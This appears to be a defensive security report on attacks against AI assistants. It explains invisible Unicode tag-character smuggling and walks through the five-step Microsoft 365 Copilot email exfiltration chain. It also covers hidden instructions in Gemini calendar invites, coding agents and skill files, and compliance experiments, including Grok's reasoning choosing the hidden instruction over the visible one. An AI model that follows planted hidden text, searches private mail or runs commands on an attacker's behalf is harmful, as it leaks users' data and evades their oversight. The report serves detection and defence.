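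The developer has to supply some of these fields. In a typical chatbot, the user's browser contacts the operator's server, which then contacts the model, so every question reaching Azure seems to come from the same address and user agent. Swift describes the user details as optional, but without them Defender can't easily distinguish one customer sending forty probes from forty customers asking a question each.

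Account logs can also reveal reconnaissance that involves no prompts. Datadog, a monitoring company, has a rule named *Azure AI models listed directly through API*, which detects someone listing the AI models in a company's Azure account. A thief with a stolen key might do this to find out which models the key can access. Datadog advises analysts to check first whether that user or program normally does such work, because administrators list models too.

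### Forty-five real alerts among ten thousand

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an application has 1,000,000 sessions a month and 50 of them are probes. A prompt classifier detects 90% of probes and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary sessions. It catches 45 probes and raises about 10,000 false alarms (1% of 999,950). Its precision is 0.4%, so an analyst would open more than 220 alerts for each probe found.

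Suppose the operator only looks at sessions that a second detector also flags. This detector checks the account for unusual addresses, software or behaviour. It detects 80% of probes and also has a false positive rate of 1%. If the two detectors' errors are independent, 36 of the 45 real alerts remain (80%), along with 100 of the 10,000 false ones (1%).

| Detection | Real alerts | False alerts | Precision | Time at 5 minutes an alert |
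|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt classifier only | 45 | About 10,000 | 0.4% | 837 hours |
| With an independent account check | 36 | About 100 | 26% | 11 hours |
| With an account check that shares many false alarms | 36 | About 3,000 | 1.2% | 253 hours |

Adding the account check loses nine real probes and saves more than 800 hours of work. Scanning costs little by comparison. At the list price danielavillarreal gives for the plan, $0.0008 per 1,000 tokens, a million sessions of 2,000 tokens each would cost $1,600.

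In the last row, the two checks' mistakes are related. The account check still flags only 1% of ordinary sessions overall, but it flags 30% of those the prompt classifier had flagged by mistake. This could easily happen in practice, because a harmless person can trigger both checks for the same reason. For example, a software developer who is curious about how a chatbot works may ask for its instructions while using a VPN and a program of their own instead of a browser. A company's security testers will set off both checks on purpose.

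Correlation between the two detectors' mistakes affects false alarms far more than detection. With detection rates of 90% and 80%, the number of probes that both flag must be between 35 and 40 out of 50. With two false positive rates of 1%, the number of ordinary sessions that both flag could be anywhere from zero to 10,000. Even if the makers of two products publish their rates, an operator can't work out the benefit of a second signal by multiplying them, and has to measure the overlap on its own traffic.

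Making half the alerts real by improving the classifier alone would require greatly reducing its false positive rate, to about 0.0045%, or one false alarm in 22,000 ordinary sessions. Checking for a marker string can meet that standard, but it only detects leaks that include the string.

### Why low severity makes sense

Security teams use severity to decide which alerts to open first. If a reconnaissance alert is right one time in 200, or even one time in four, treating it as an emergency would take time away from more urgent alerts. Low severity lets the team keep these alerts as evidence without investigating each one as it arrives.

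The evidence becomes useful when other suspicious activity occurs. Microsoft says Defender groups related signals from its products into incidents, so an analyst can see a sequence instead of separate alerts. Suppose an account triggers the reconnaissance alert on Monday, and on Thursday the application returns an unusual amount of customer data to that account. Thursday's event would deserve an investigation anyway, but Monday's alert makes an innocent explanation less likely and gives the analyst an earlier date from which to read the logs.

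Two alerts about the same message are much weaker evidence. If a user asks an assistant to ignore its rules and print its instructions, that one request may trigger both the jailbreak and reconnaissance alerts. An operator who raises the severity whenever two alerts arrive together should require them to come from different events or different kinds of data, such as a prompt and a sign-in record.

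Correlation also depends on the attacker keeping some detail the same. In the demonstration by Pasquini and colleagues, the probes and the later injection shared no account or address. To reconstruct such a case, operators need to keep low-severity alerts for weeks or months, and someone may still have to connect the probes to the injection by hand.

Low severity is a poor default for some applications. If a system prompt contains a working password, extracting the prompt is a serious breach, and the operator should raise the severity until the password is removed. A higher severity is also reasonable for an internal tool with fifty users, because so few sessions produce few false alarms and a person can read every alert.

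### How MITRE and OWASP classify the behaviour

Microsoft labels each alert with a "MITRE tactic", an attacker's general aim as listed in one of the catalogues from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. The labels look closer to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, than to ATLAS, its catalogue for AI. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research programme, has also mapped some of the alerts to ATT&CK. It counts the alert for access through Tor as partial detection of "Multi-hop Proxy", and the one for malicious links in answers as partial detection of "Defacement". Both matches are reasonable, but they would apply equally to any other server.

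ATLAS fits the reconnaissance alert better, but it splits the behaviour among several tactics. Scanning for a target is classed as reconnaissance, and questioning an application to learn its instructions, tools or model family is classed as discovery. Extracting a whole system prompt is also listed under exfiltration, the theft of data, and getting past guardrails is listed under jailbreaking. A team that reports its alerts by ATLAS tactic would therefore have to read each reconnaissance alert to classify it. Microsoft's label for the agents' instruction alert, "Impact", fits least well, since reading the instructions doesn't damage or disrupt anything.

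OWASP sorts by weakness instead of by the attacker's aim. Its 2025 list of the ten main risks for language-model applications includes Prompt Injection, which covers jailbreaks, as LLM01 and System Prompt Leakage as LLM07. It has no separate entry for questions about capabilities, which seems right, because an application that describes what it can do has no flaw. Entries and numbers differ between editions, so it helps to check which one a vendor uses. Microsoft's post on hunting for AI threats lists sensitive data disclosure as LLM06, its number in the older list, but the 2025 list has it as LLM02. The older list also had no separate entry for system prompt leakage.

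OWASP's main advice is to keep passwords, keys, database names and descriptions of user permissions out of the system prompt, so that a leak doesn't matter. It tells developers to store this information in systems that the model can't read directly. Training a model to keep its instructions private may help, but OWASP considers a separate check on the output more dependable. If an agent's tasks need different levels of access, OWASP recommends using several agents, each with only the permissions its task requires.

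*ProxyPrompt* (Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues, 2025) offers a better way to hide the system prompt. It replaces the prompt with a substitute that makes the model do the same job but is of little use to someone who extracts it. In tests on 264 combinations of model and prompt, it protected 94.7% of the prompts, compared with 42.8% for the next-best defence. It could suit a company whose prompt is a trade secret, but it still leaves about one prompt in twenty exposed, which is too many if the prompts contain passwords.

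Following OWASP's advice usually means moving a decision from the prompt into ordinary code. Suppose an assistant looks up orders in a database. An unsafe version puts the database password in the system prompt and tells the model to show customers only their own orders. A safer version gives the model a tool that accepts an order number. The operator's server holds the password, identifies the customer from their login and refuses any order that belongs to someone else. An attacker who extracts the safer version's prompt learns that the tool exists, but can't use it to read another customer's orders.

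## Invisible tag characters and the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw of 2024

An assistant that searches its user's email can leak private data even if its system prompt contains no secrets. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that an outsider could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, find private messages and put them in an ordinary-looking link. The stolen text was invisible on screen because it consisted of tag characters.

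### From language tags to flags

Tag characters were first used to mark the language of plain text, for instance so that software could choose between the Chinese and Japanese forms of a shared character. Unicode now advises against that use. trackr.live's *Invisible Unicode Tags Smuggle Instructions Past Your LLM Filter* notes that tag characters still have a limited use in emoji. The flag of Scotland, for example, is a black flag followed by five tag characters that spell a region code and a sixth that ends the sequence.

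Each tag character that mirrors an ASCII character has a code point exactly E0000 (hexadecimal) higher. Capital L is U+004C, for instance, and its tag counterpart is U+E004C. Because the space and punctuation marks also have counterparts, tag characters can spell out English sentences. The linguistics blog Language Log's post *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* calls the block a "ghost echo" of ASCII. It links to a file that seems to contain only a pair of square brackets. A program that lists code points shows twelve more characters between them, which spell the blog's name.

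Tag characters are invisible because the official rule is not to display them, which made sense for labels that only software needed. Some of the blog's readers did see a string of accented letters and symbols in the file, because their browsers had guessed its encoding wrongly. Mark Liberman replied that browsers would probably be safer if they always displayed tag characters as gibberish.

### An instruction in pasted text

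On 11 January 2024, according to Cisco, the researcher Riley Goodside posted a prompt injection written in tag characters. The AI security company Protect AI says it combined an ordinary question about some pasted text, harmless-looking visible text such as a row of emoji, and an invisible instruction at the end. ChatGPT followed the instruction and called the image generator DALL-E to make a picture.

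Tag characters generally stay invisible when pasted into another program, so a person can paste a hidden instruction into a chat without knowing it. White text on a white page, an older way for attackers to hide text, usually becomes visible when pasted.

Rehberger followed up within days with *ASCII Smuggler Tool*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. He pointed out that models can also write tag characters, and built a chatbot that turned a user's text into invisible characters and printed them between two visible words. A model's answer can therefore contain text that its user never sees but may forward to someone else. This weakens the common safeguard of having a person approve an AI system's actions, because the person may approve an email without seeing all of it.

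Rehberger called the technique ASCII smuggling. Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggling and Hidden Prompt Instructions* advises developers to remove tag characters from both a model's input and its output.

### Why models can follow the text

These demonstrations show that some models follow instructions written in tag characters, but they don't show why. Rehberger suggested that the training data contained such characters, but he didn't report testing this.

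Cisco relays an untested explanation that the tokeniser separates out the ordinary letter from the tag character. This explanation needs adjusting for tokenisers that work on bytes. In UTF-8, an ordinary L is the single byte 4C, while the tag L is F3 A0 81 8C, which doesn't contain 4C. The last two bytes do identify the letter, so a model could learn which letter they stand for, much as it learns that "L" and "l" are related. Training two similar models, one with tag characters in its data and one without, would help to test this.

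A model can distinguish tag characters without following the instructions they encode. In Embrace The Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf*, Rehberger compared two models inside Windsurf, a program for writing code with AI. Windsurf's own SWE-1 seemed to detect the characters but didn't treat them as instructions, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 did. *Ascii Smuggling*, part of the documentation for garak, a tool that tests models for weaknesses, also says to expect differences between models. Measuring how often each model follows hidden text takes repeated trials rather than a few demonstrations.

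### How Copilot could leak private messages

Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes the attack, which had five steps:

1. The attacker sends the victim an email, or shares a document, that contains instructions for Copilot.
2. The victim asks Copilot about it, and Copilot follows the instructions.
3. Copilot searches for the victim's other messages without asking for approval.
4. Copilot writes what it finds in tag characters, inside a link to the attacker's website.
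5. The victim clicks the link, and the browser sends the full address, including the hidden part, to the attacker's server.

Rehberger used this to extract sales figures and Slack login codes. The victim had to click a link because Microsoft had already closed a route that required no click. In 2023 he had reported that Bing Chat, which later became Copilot, could leak data by loading an image.

Each step used an ordinary Copilot feature, whether reading incoming email, searching the mailbox or providing links. The leak came from giving one assistant a stranger's text, access to private data and a way to send data out.

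The attack could have worked with visible text too. In *51 items tagged “promptinjection”*, Simon Willison describes a similar flaw in Amazon Q for Business, where a link's URL could contain the chat history. Hiding the data makes the link look less suspicious, so the victim is more likely to click it.

A defender could have found traces of Rehberger's attack in three places. His email included a few tag characters as an example for Copilot to copy, so a search of incoming mail would have detected them. Copilot's answer contained a longer run of tag characters. Clicking the link would also leave a record, because browsers rewrite tag characters in a web address as visible percent codes. Each hidden character becomes twelve visible ones, so a 100-character message adds 1,200 characters to the address.

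A company that records full web addresses can search them for the code "%F3%A0", which should be very rare in normal browsing. But many companies record only the name of the site, because encryption hides the rest of the address. Searching email and answers for tag characters also requires keeping the original text. An operator who normalises text before logging it may destroy the evidence, according to trackr.live.

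### Where the chain can break

| Part of the attack | Control | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a stranger's text | No reliable control | Prompt injection still worked in Copilot after the fix |
| Search for private messages | Ask the user to approve each search | Frequent interruptions, which users may learn to click through |
| Hidden data in the link | Remove tag characters from answers | The attacker can use visible text or other invisible characters |
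| Link to the attacker's site | Don't display links, or allow only approved sites | Users lose some useful links |

Rehberger recommended that Microsoft stop calling tools automatically, stop interpreting and displaying tag characters, and ideally stop displaying links. He asked how Microsoft had fixed the flaw but got no answer. His exploits no longer worked, and Copilot no longer seemed to display links, so the fix probably broke at least the last part of the exploit chain.

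Amazon had fixed Q for Business by preventing it from producing any links. In January 2024, Willison had the impression that Microsoft's product did the same. But Rehberger's February demonstration relied on a clickable link, so any protection Microsoft had then can't have covered every case.

Blocking links is a stronger control than removing tag characters because it also stops the visible version of the leak, but it disrupts users more. Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* (2025) shows that other invisible characters can also carry data out, and that a leak can happen when a user copies an answer and pastes it somewhere else, which blocking links wouldn't stop.

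Rehberger first reported the smuggling problem to Microsoft on 17 January 2024. Microsoft closed the report as low severity the next day. He replied that the severity would be higher if the flaw were part of a longer attack, but received no response. On 10 February he sent a new report that demonstrated how sales data could be stolen, and Microsoft opened a case three days later. He shared the version that stole Slack codes on 14 March.

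On 9 April Microsoft asked for time until the end of May, and on 16 May it was still working on a comprehensive fix. By 2 July Rehberger could no longer reproduce the attack. Microsoft said on 22 August that it had no concerns about disclosure, and he presented the flaw at a conference on 24 August. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Exposes User Data Risks* dates his blog post to 26 August.

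The flaw may therefore have remained open for more than five months after the first report. Microsoft needed to rate the problem as part of Copilot, which could already search private messages and display links. The low rating was understandable for invisible text alone, which can't send data anywhere on its own.

### FireTail's tests and Google's reply

In 2025 FireTail, a security company, tested six AI assistants with tag characters. According to Cybersecurity News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini*, ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to remove the characters, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek were vulnerable.

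*ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, by a researcher writing as vict0ni, describes an attack through Google Calendar. An invitation displayed the title "Meeting", but Gemini also processed hidden text and told the user that the meeting was optional. Other hidden text made Gemini give a false organiser and a different meeting link. The attack worked without the user accepting the invitation.

FireTail reported the problem to Google on 18 September 2025, and Google declined to act. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google as saying that the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning it works by deceiving a person. Google added that a fix "would not make our users less prone to such attacks". TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* takes this to mean that responsibility falls on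 the user.

Google's argument has some merit, because anyone can send an invitation with a false organiser in visible text, and removing tag characters wouldn't prevent that. But a careful user who opens such an invitation can see what it contains. With tag characters, the invitation looks normal, and the false details come from an assistant the user trusts. Infopackets' *Google Dismisses 'ASCII Smuggling' Attack in Gemini* reports a similar reply from FireTail's chief executive, Jeremy Snider, who said that reducing the risk of social engineering does make users safer. He suggested that organisations consider turning off Gemini's automatic access to email and calendars until Google fixed the problem.

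Google's argument is much weaker for agents that act on their own. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* covers Jules, Google's coding agent, which can work on tasks described on the code-sharing site GitHub. Hidden text in a task description could make Jules add malicious code or run commands. Jules acts on the hidden text directly, so the attack works without deceiving anyone.

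Google doesn't seem to have publicly changed its position on tag characters, but it has acknowledged related problems in Antigravity, its program for writing code with AI agents. In November 2025, Willison noted that Google listed data theft through prompt injection in Antigravity as a known issue it was working to fix.

FireTail's *Peek a Boo Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (2026) tested a related method that hides instructions behind an emoji. The method worked on Gemini and, on the second attempt, on Grok, but not on Meta's assistant, ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Claude. Because the methods differ, DeepSeek's better result doesn't show that it had started removing tag characters.

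### Who should remove the characters

FireTail's result for Claude seems to conflict with Rehberger's findings. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* says Claude models are known to follow tag characters. It adds that, as far as Rehberger knew in August 2025, Anthropic didn't intend to change this. FireTail tested finished assistants, while Rehberger tested other companies' products that used Claude models. If Anthropic filtered text in its own chat application but not in the service it sold to developers, both findings would be correct.

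OpenAI was the only vendor Rehberger knew of that had dealt with the problem in the model or its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the model. Dealing with it there protects every product built on the model, even those whose developers have never heard of tag characters. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* says that he had told all the major model makers about the problem, most of them at least 16 months earlier. He kept finding it in new products in the meantime.

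However, a model maker can't know what every customer needs. A tool that checks documents for hidden text might need tag characters to reach the model, and removing all of them would turn the Scottish flag emoji into a plain black flag. Letting developers turn the filter off would address most of this objection.

An application's developer knows more about where text came from and what the model can do with it. Sourcegraph fixed Amp, its coding agent, soon after Rehberger reported the problem in June 2025, apparently by cleaning the input. Amazon fixed the flaw in Q Developer within 34 days but, according to Rehberger, didn't plan a public advisory, so people using an old version might not learn they needed to update.

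The third option is for the interface to warn the user. Karliner (2025), in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, showed that invisible characters in a rules file, which gives a coding assistant standing instructions, could make the assistant write malicious code. According to PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of AI threats, GitHub responded by adding a warning on its website for files that contain hidden Unicode text, while the AI code editor company Cursor said the risk was the users' responsibility.

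GitHub's warning gives users a fair chance to notice the problem, but it can't help if an assistant reads the file before anyone opens it on the website. Cursor's position is harder to defend, because users can't review text that their editor doesn't show them.

The developer who lets a model run commands or read private email has the clearest duty to limit the damage. But model makers would probably prevent more attacks by filtering invisible tag characters in their APIs by default, since so many developers have separately made the same mistake.

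### Hidden instructions in agent skills

A skill is a folder of instructions for an AI agent on how to do a particular task. Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025, and other companies' agents now use them. The agent loads a skill's name and description at the start and the full instructions only when it needs them. People share skills online, so someone may install one after reading what looks like the whole file.

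In February 2026, Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* described a test of whether such a review would catch tag characters. Rehberger copied a skill about secure programming from OpenAI's public collection and added an invisible instruction. When he used the altered copy in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the agent printed a phrase he had chosen and ran a command that downloaded and executed a script from his website.

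Claude Code normally asks the user before it runs a command, but Rehberger had turned on automatic approval for the demonstration. With approval required, an attentive user could have seen the command on screen and refused it, even though the instruction behind it was invisible.

When Rehberger repeated the test on 10 February, Claude Code consistently detected the invisible characters and refused. He thought Anthropic had changed something during the previous week but couldn't tell whether the protection was intentional. Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, had no such protection for skills when he checked. If the website removed tag characters from chat messages, as FireTail's earlier test suggests, that filter didn't cover skill files.

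Rehberger also wrote a simple scanner and ran it on OpenAI's skills and on a public collection for OpenClaw, another AI agent. It found invisible characters but no clear sign of an attack. Most of the characters were ordinary parts of emoji, and a few were test cases for security scanners.

Rehberger's scanner gives a serious warning when it finds more than ten tag characters in a row. This catches all but the shortest hidden sentences and doesn't trigger on the Scottish flag emoji, which has only six. He had seen other skill scanners that didn't check for tag characters.

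These cases show that hidden instructions in skills can work, but they do not show that attackers commonly use them. The evidence of criminal use is better for email, where Microsoft (2026) observed a high-volume phishing campaign that used tag characters.

Skills can also hide instructions without any unusual characters. *When Skills Lie* (2026) tested instructions in an HTML comment, which disappears when software displays the file as a formatted page but remains in the raw text the model receives. A search for invisible characters won't find the comment because it consists of ordinary letters. The hidden comment influenced the models tested. When a system prompt forbade sensitive actions, the models stopped making the malicious tool calls and told the user about the suspicious text.

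## An experiment on whether models follow invisible instructions

In *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026), Marcus Graves, an independent researcher, measured how often five models from OpenAI and Anthropic follow invisible instructions, which Rehberger's demonstrations don't show. The experiment covered two encodings and 8,308 graded answers. The title reverses the idea of a CAPTCHA, a test that people can pass and machines can't, because a model can read hidden text that a person can't see.

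### Thirty questions with two answers

Graves wrote 30 trivia questions on subjects such as geography, food and astronomy. Each came with an invisible instruction to give a particular wrong answer. A model that gave that answer had almost certainly read the instruction.

One encoding used tag characters, one for each letter. The other used zero-width characters, eight for each letter, so a 12-character instruction became 96 invisible characters. Graves tested each encoding with four levels of help:

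1. The model got no hint that the question contained hidden text.
2. The system prompt named the invisible characters and said that they encoded an instruction.
3. The system prompt also gave the full decoding rules.
4. The system prompt gave the full rules, and the hidden text was worded as an attack that told the model to ignore its previous instructions.

This makes eight conditions, plus a control with no hidden text. Graves ran all nine with and without a tool that let the model write and run Python code. In most conditions, each model answered every question three times, for a total of 90 answers.

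A program graded the answers by searching for the hidden word and the correct word. The compliance rate is the share of answers that contained the hidden word but not the correct one.

### The effect of tools and hints

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Zero-width characters | Tag characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% | 18.2% | 43.3% |
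| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 20.6% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

All four columns average over the hint levels. The first two also combine both encodings, and the last two combine the runs with and without tools.

The code tool raised compliance in every model. A model without it has to keep track of a long string of nearly identical units to decode 96 zero-width characters, while a few lines of code can decode them exactly. Graves found that the answers that complied using the tool typically contained such code.

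An operator who records tool calls can look for hidden-character attacks by searching the records for code that turns invisible characters into letters. The search will also flag a programmer who asks a coding assistant to examine a strange file, but customers of a shop's assistant would have little reason to make such a request. The search won't find anything if the model decoded the text without a tool.

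Tools had little effect without hints. Compliance was at most 1.1% for any model with neither tools nor hints, and 0 to 11% with tools alone. With both, it reached 98 to 100% in the most susceptible combinations.

In the hinted conditions, the system prompt tells the model that hidden text is present and, at the higher hint levels, how to read it. A model that follows the text is arguably doing what its operator asked, so the high figures measure whether a model can decode hidden text when told how. Someone who plants text in a web page or an email can't edit the system prompt, so the unhinted figures are the better guide to that risk. Graves makes the same distinction, saying the hinted figures apply to attackers who can also influence the model's surroundings, for instance by writing the description of a tool that an agent loads.

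The two cases can overlap. Embrace The Red points out that a prompt injection can itself ask the model to decode something, so a planted document could carry its own hint. A careful reader might notice the hint if it is in visible text, and a model should trust a document less than its system prompt. Graves didn't test hints placed in documents, but I expect the compliance rate to fall between his hinted and unhinted figures.

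Even a low rate can be useful to an attacker who sends the same text to many people. At 1%, hidden text in 10,000 emails would influence about 100 assistants. The measured 1.1% comes from one answer in 90, so the true rate could be as high as about 6%.

### Does the wording of an attack matter?

Graves also compared plain hidden instructions with the version that told the model to ignore its previous instructions. The attack wording lowered compliance from 32.0% to 23.9% for Claude Opus and from 11.8% to 6.1% for GPT-5.2, which he takes as a sign that their makers trained them to resist it. The same wording raised Claude Sonnet's compliance from 43.7% to 59.6%.

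The increase for Sonnet is probably an artefact of the averaging. The attack wording appeared only alongside full decoding rules, while the plain average covers three hint levels, including the unhinted one, where models hardly ever complied. Sonnet's unhinted rate can't have been above about 6%, the average of 1.1% and 11%. If the three levels had equally many answers, its plain rate with hints was at least:

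(3 × 43.7% − 6%) / 2 ≈ 62.5%

That is slightly higher than the 59.6% for the attack wording. So the phrase "ignore all previous instructions" probably didn't help with Sonnet either, and an attacker loses little by leaving it out. A detector that decodes hidden text and searches for that phrase would miss the plainer instructions, which worked at least as well on the three models that complied most.

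### Why the provider matters

When given tools and plain hints, GPT-5.2 followed 69 to 70% of the instructions written in zero-width characters but almost none of those written in tag characters. Claude Opus followed all the instructions in tag characters and 48 to 68% of those in zero-width characters.

An attacker who knows the provider can choose the encoding that is more likely to work, which is a reason to fingerprint the model first. But Graves notes that an attacker could include both encodings in the same text, so an operator can't rely on hiding the model's identity and needs a filter that handles both.

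The pattern is also less regular than the paper's summary suggests. Claude Haiku did slightly better with zero-width characters than with tag characters, and GPT-4o-mini rarely followed either. The evidence for a difference between providers comes mainly from GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus, and partly from Sonnet.

Graves hypothesises that the tokenisers may explain the difference. OpenAI's might keep zero-width characters distinct while merging tag characters, and Anthropic's might do the opposite. He didn't inspect the tokenisers.

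*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) gives some reason to doubt it. The study tested 130 invisible characters on ten tokenisers. Nine of the tokenisers, including those OpenAI used for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, kept every character. But when the researchers asked ChatGPT through its website to repeat the characters, it reproduced only 32, or 33 when they were in a file.

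Those totals are consistent with a filter that removes tag characters. Unicode has 97 tag characters in the categories the researchers drew from, and if all 97 were in the set, removing them would leave exactly 33. This is an inference from the numbers, and even if the website has a filter, the API that Graves used may not. But a filter there would explain why GPT-5.2 failed with tag characters even when it had a code tool and full decoding rules, since the characters would never have reached the model.

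Claude Opus may have done better with tag characters because they use one character per letter instead of eight. A filter at OpenAI wouldn't explain that result.

### Weaknesses in the experiment

The paper covers models from two providers, so the results may not apply to other companies' models. Graves, the sole author, has published his code and raw data, which makes the work easier to check than most earlier demonstrations.

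The automatic grading is a larger concern. On the control questions, which had no hidden text, the program marked only 62 to 90% of answers correct, depending on the condition. Claude Haiku's score fell from 82% without tools to 62% with them. Graves attributes the fall to long answers that the word search failed to match, not to a loss of knowledge. If so, the program may also have missed some answers that followed the hidden instruction.

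The program also doesn't distinguish between obeying the hidden text and warning about it. If a model gives the correct answer and adds that hidden text asked for another word, the program counts the response as partial because it contains both words. If the model reports the hidden word but leaves out the correct answer, the program counts it as having complied.

The statistical tests probably make the results look more certain than they are, because asking 30 questions three times each doesn't give 90 independent observations. This hardly matters for a rise from 0.8% to 49.2%, but it matters for small differences such as Haiku's preference for zero-width characters.

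The paper appears to mislabel one set of figures. It ranks the models with "tools ON" as Sonnet 47.4%, Opus 30.1%, Haiku 25.0%, GPT-5.2 10.3% and GPT-4o-mini 0.9%, but its own table of results with tools gives much higher rates, such as 71.2% for Sonnet. The ranked figures match the combined results of the runs with and without tools. Haiku's two rates, 0.8% and 49.2%, average 25.0%. The order of the models is the same either way, but quoting the ranked figures as results with tools would understate the effect of tools.

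### Newer and open-weight models

OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced the models Graves tested. Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026) report more recent results in *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses*. They wanted to help teachers detect students who paste an assignment into a chatbot and submit the answer unchanged, so they added an instruction in tag characters to four assignments. The instruction was to begin the answer with a reminder about academic honesty and end it with a fixed phrase. They gave no decoding hints and tried each assignment three times per model, up to the end of July 2026.

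| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| Followed every time | Claude 3 to 4, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 to 3, Grok 4 Fast, Qwen3-235B |
| Followed less than half the time | DeepSeek V3 and V3.1, Codestral |
| Received the characters but never followed them | Qwen2.5-72B |
| Never followed, apparently because the characters didn't reach the model | GPT-5 series, Mistral Large and Medium, Llama 3, Llama 4 Scout |

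The ratings combine new measurements with other people's published tests. With only twelve trials, a result of "every time" is compatible with a true rate as low as 78%, and "never" with a true rate as high as 22%. If FireTail had stopped after one attempt, it would have recorded Grok as resistant to its emoji-based text.

The explanation for the last row is also uncertain. Aiersilan and colleagues think that tag characters don't survive the tokenisers of Mistral Large and Medium. But in the 2025 tokeniser study, Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, repeated all 130 invisible characters when they were typed in directly.

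The high rating for Claude 4 seems to contradict Graves, who found almost no compliance without hints, but the two tasks were different. In Graves's test, following the hidden text meant giving a wrong answer in place of the right one, so the model had to choose between the hidden instruction and the user's question. The teachers' hidden instruction only added a request, so the model could follow it and still do the assignment. It was also longer and, by default, came at the end of the prompt.

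A real attacker would probably prefer an instruction of the second kind, because a user who gets the expected answer has less reason for suspicion. Graves's figures for tests without decoding hints may therefore understate the risk from a planted document. Claude Code followed Rehberger's altered skill file, which also had no decoding instructions. According to Embrace The Red, the method also worked in GitHub Copilot with a Claude 4.5 model.

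In August 2026, Aiersilan and colleagues tested five newer models. Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash each followed the hidden text in all six of their trials. GPT-5.6 Sol ignored it, which the researchers again attribute to filtering. Claude Opus 5 told the user that the message contained hidden instructions, summarised them and said it hadn't acted on them.

Opus 5's warning also means that tag characters now reach the model through Anthropic's chat product. According to Cybersecurity News, FireTail's 2025 test had suggested that Claude removed them. A warning is more useful to the user than silent removal, because the user learns that someone has tampered with the text. But unlike a filter that deletes the characters, it depends on the model noticing them every time.

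The same researchers added a visible sentence telling the model to disregard instructions inside the pasted text. With three versions of this sentence, Grok and the two Gemini models followed the hidden text in only 4 of 51 trials, compared with 18 of 18 without it. A request for an answer with no extra lines worked on Gemini 3.6 Flash but hardly at all on the other two. Grok's displayed reasoning included the conflict between the visible and invisible instructions, then favoured the invisible one.

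An operator could easily put a similar sentence in the system prompt. It may protect less well against an attacker, because the teachers didn't write their hidden text to overcome such a sentence.

These results differ so much between versions and products that an operator should test the application it runs. Garak's documentation describes ready-made tests for hidden text and warns that guardrails often haven't been trained on such text. The operator should repeat each test many times with the application's usual tools switched on, and run the tests again whenever the model changes.

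## A 2026 phishing campaign that used tag characters against email filters

An attacker can email hidden instructions to someone whose AI assistant reads their messages, as Rehberger did with Copilot. To find such emails, Microsoft added a rule to Defender for Office 365 that searches incoming mail for tag characters. This email security product is separate from the Defender for Cloud alerts on AI applications. In February 2026, the rule suddenly began flagging more than a million messages a day. Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026), in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*, report that the messages Microsoft sampled offered business loans and credit and contained no hidden instructions for an AI model. The senders had used tag characters to get past email filters.

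### How Microsoft developed the rule

The first version flagged any message that contained a tag character. It kept flagging a few legitimate messages, all of which contained the flag emoji of England, Scotland or Wales. The English and Welsh flags use tag characters in the same way as the Scottish one, and the region code for Wales is "gbwls".

Microsoft excluded the three flags but doesn't explain how. The safest way is to ignore only the exact flag sequences and still check the rest of the message, because otherwise one flag would exempt a whole email. TNW's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word* notes that a plan to use tag characters for regional flags mostly failed, which is probably why three exceptions were enough.

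Most of the remaining hits were also harmless. They came from email-security gateways (servers that check an organisation's mail before delivery), mailbox providers, and researchers who were forwarding or testing messages with tag characters. Microsoft used these hits as a baseline, so that a sudden rise would suggest attackers had started using the characters. Microsoft (2021) had reasoned similarly about soft hyphens and word joiners, two other characters that readers usually can't see. It explained that neither is malicious in itself, but that an unexplained rise in their use may mean attackers have changed their methods.

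### Millions of messages, but only on weekdays

| Date in 2026 | Messages flagged |
|---|---|
| Sunday 8 February | About 21,000 |
| Monday 9 February | More than 1.3 million |
| Wednesday 11 February | More than 2.3 million |
| Thursday 26 February | About 2.37 million, the peak |
| Late March | Roughly 80% fewer per weekday than at first |
| After 15 May | A sharp drop |
| Mid-June | Low numbers with occasional small spikes |

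Microsoft gives two different figures for the earlier baseline. In a chart caption, it puts the rule's daily hits in the "low-thousands" through 8 February, but in the main text it gives roughly 21,000 for that day. In the caption, it also describes the rise in volume as about two orders of magnitude, or a hundredfold. The larger baseline fits that description somewhat better, since a rise from 21,000 to 1.3 million is about 62-fold, while a rise from 3,000 would be more than 400-fold. HotHardware's *Microsoft Exposes Sneaky Unicode Trick Hiding In Millions Of Emails* reports 5,000 to 20,000 messages from about 2 February and treats them as the start of the campaign, whereas Microsoft treats the hits before 9 February as mostly harmless background.

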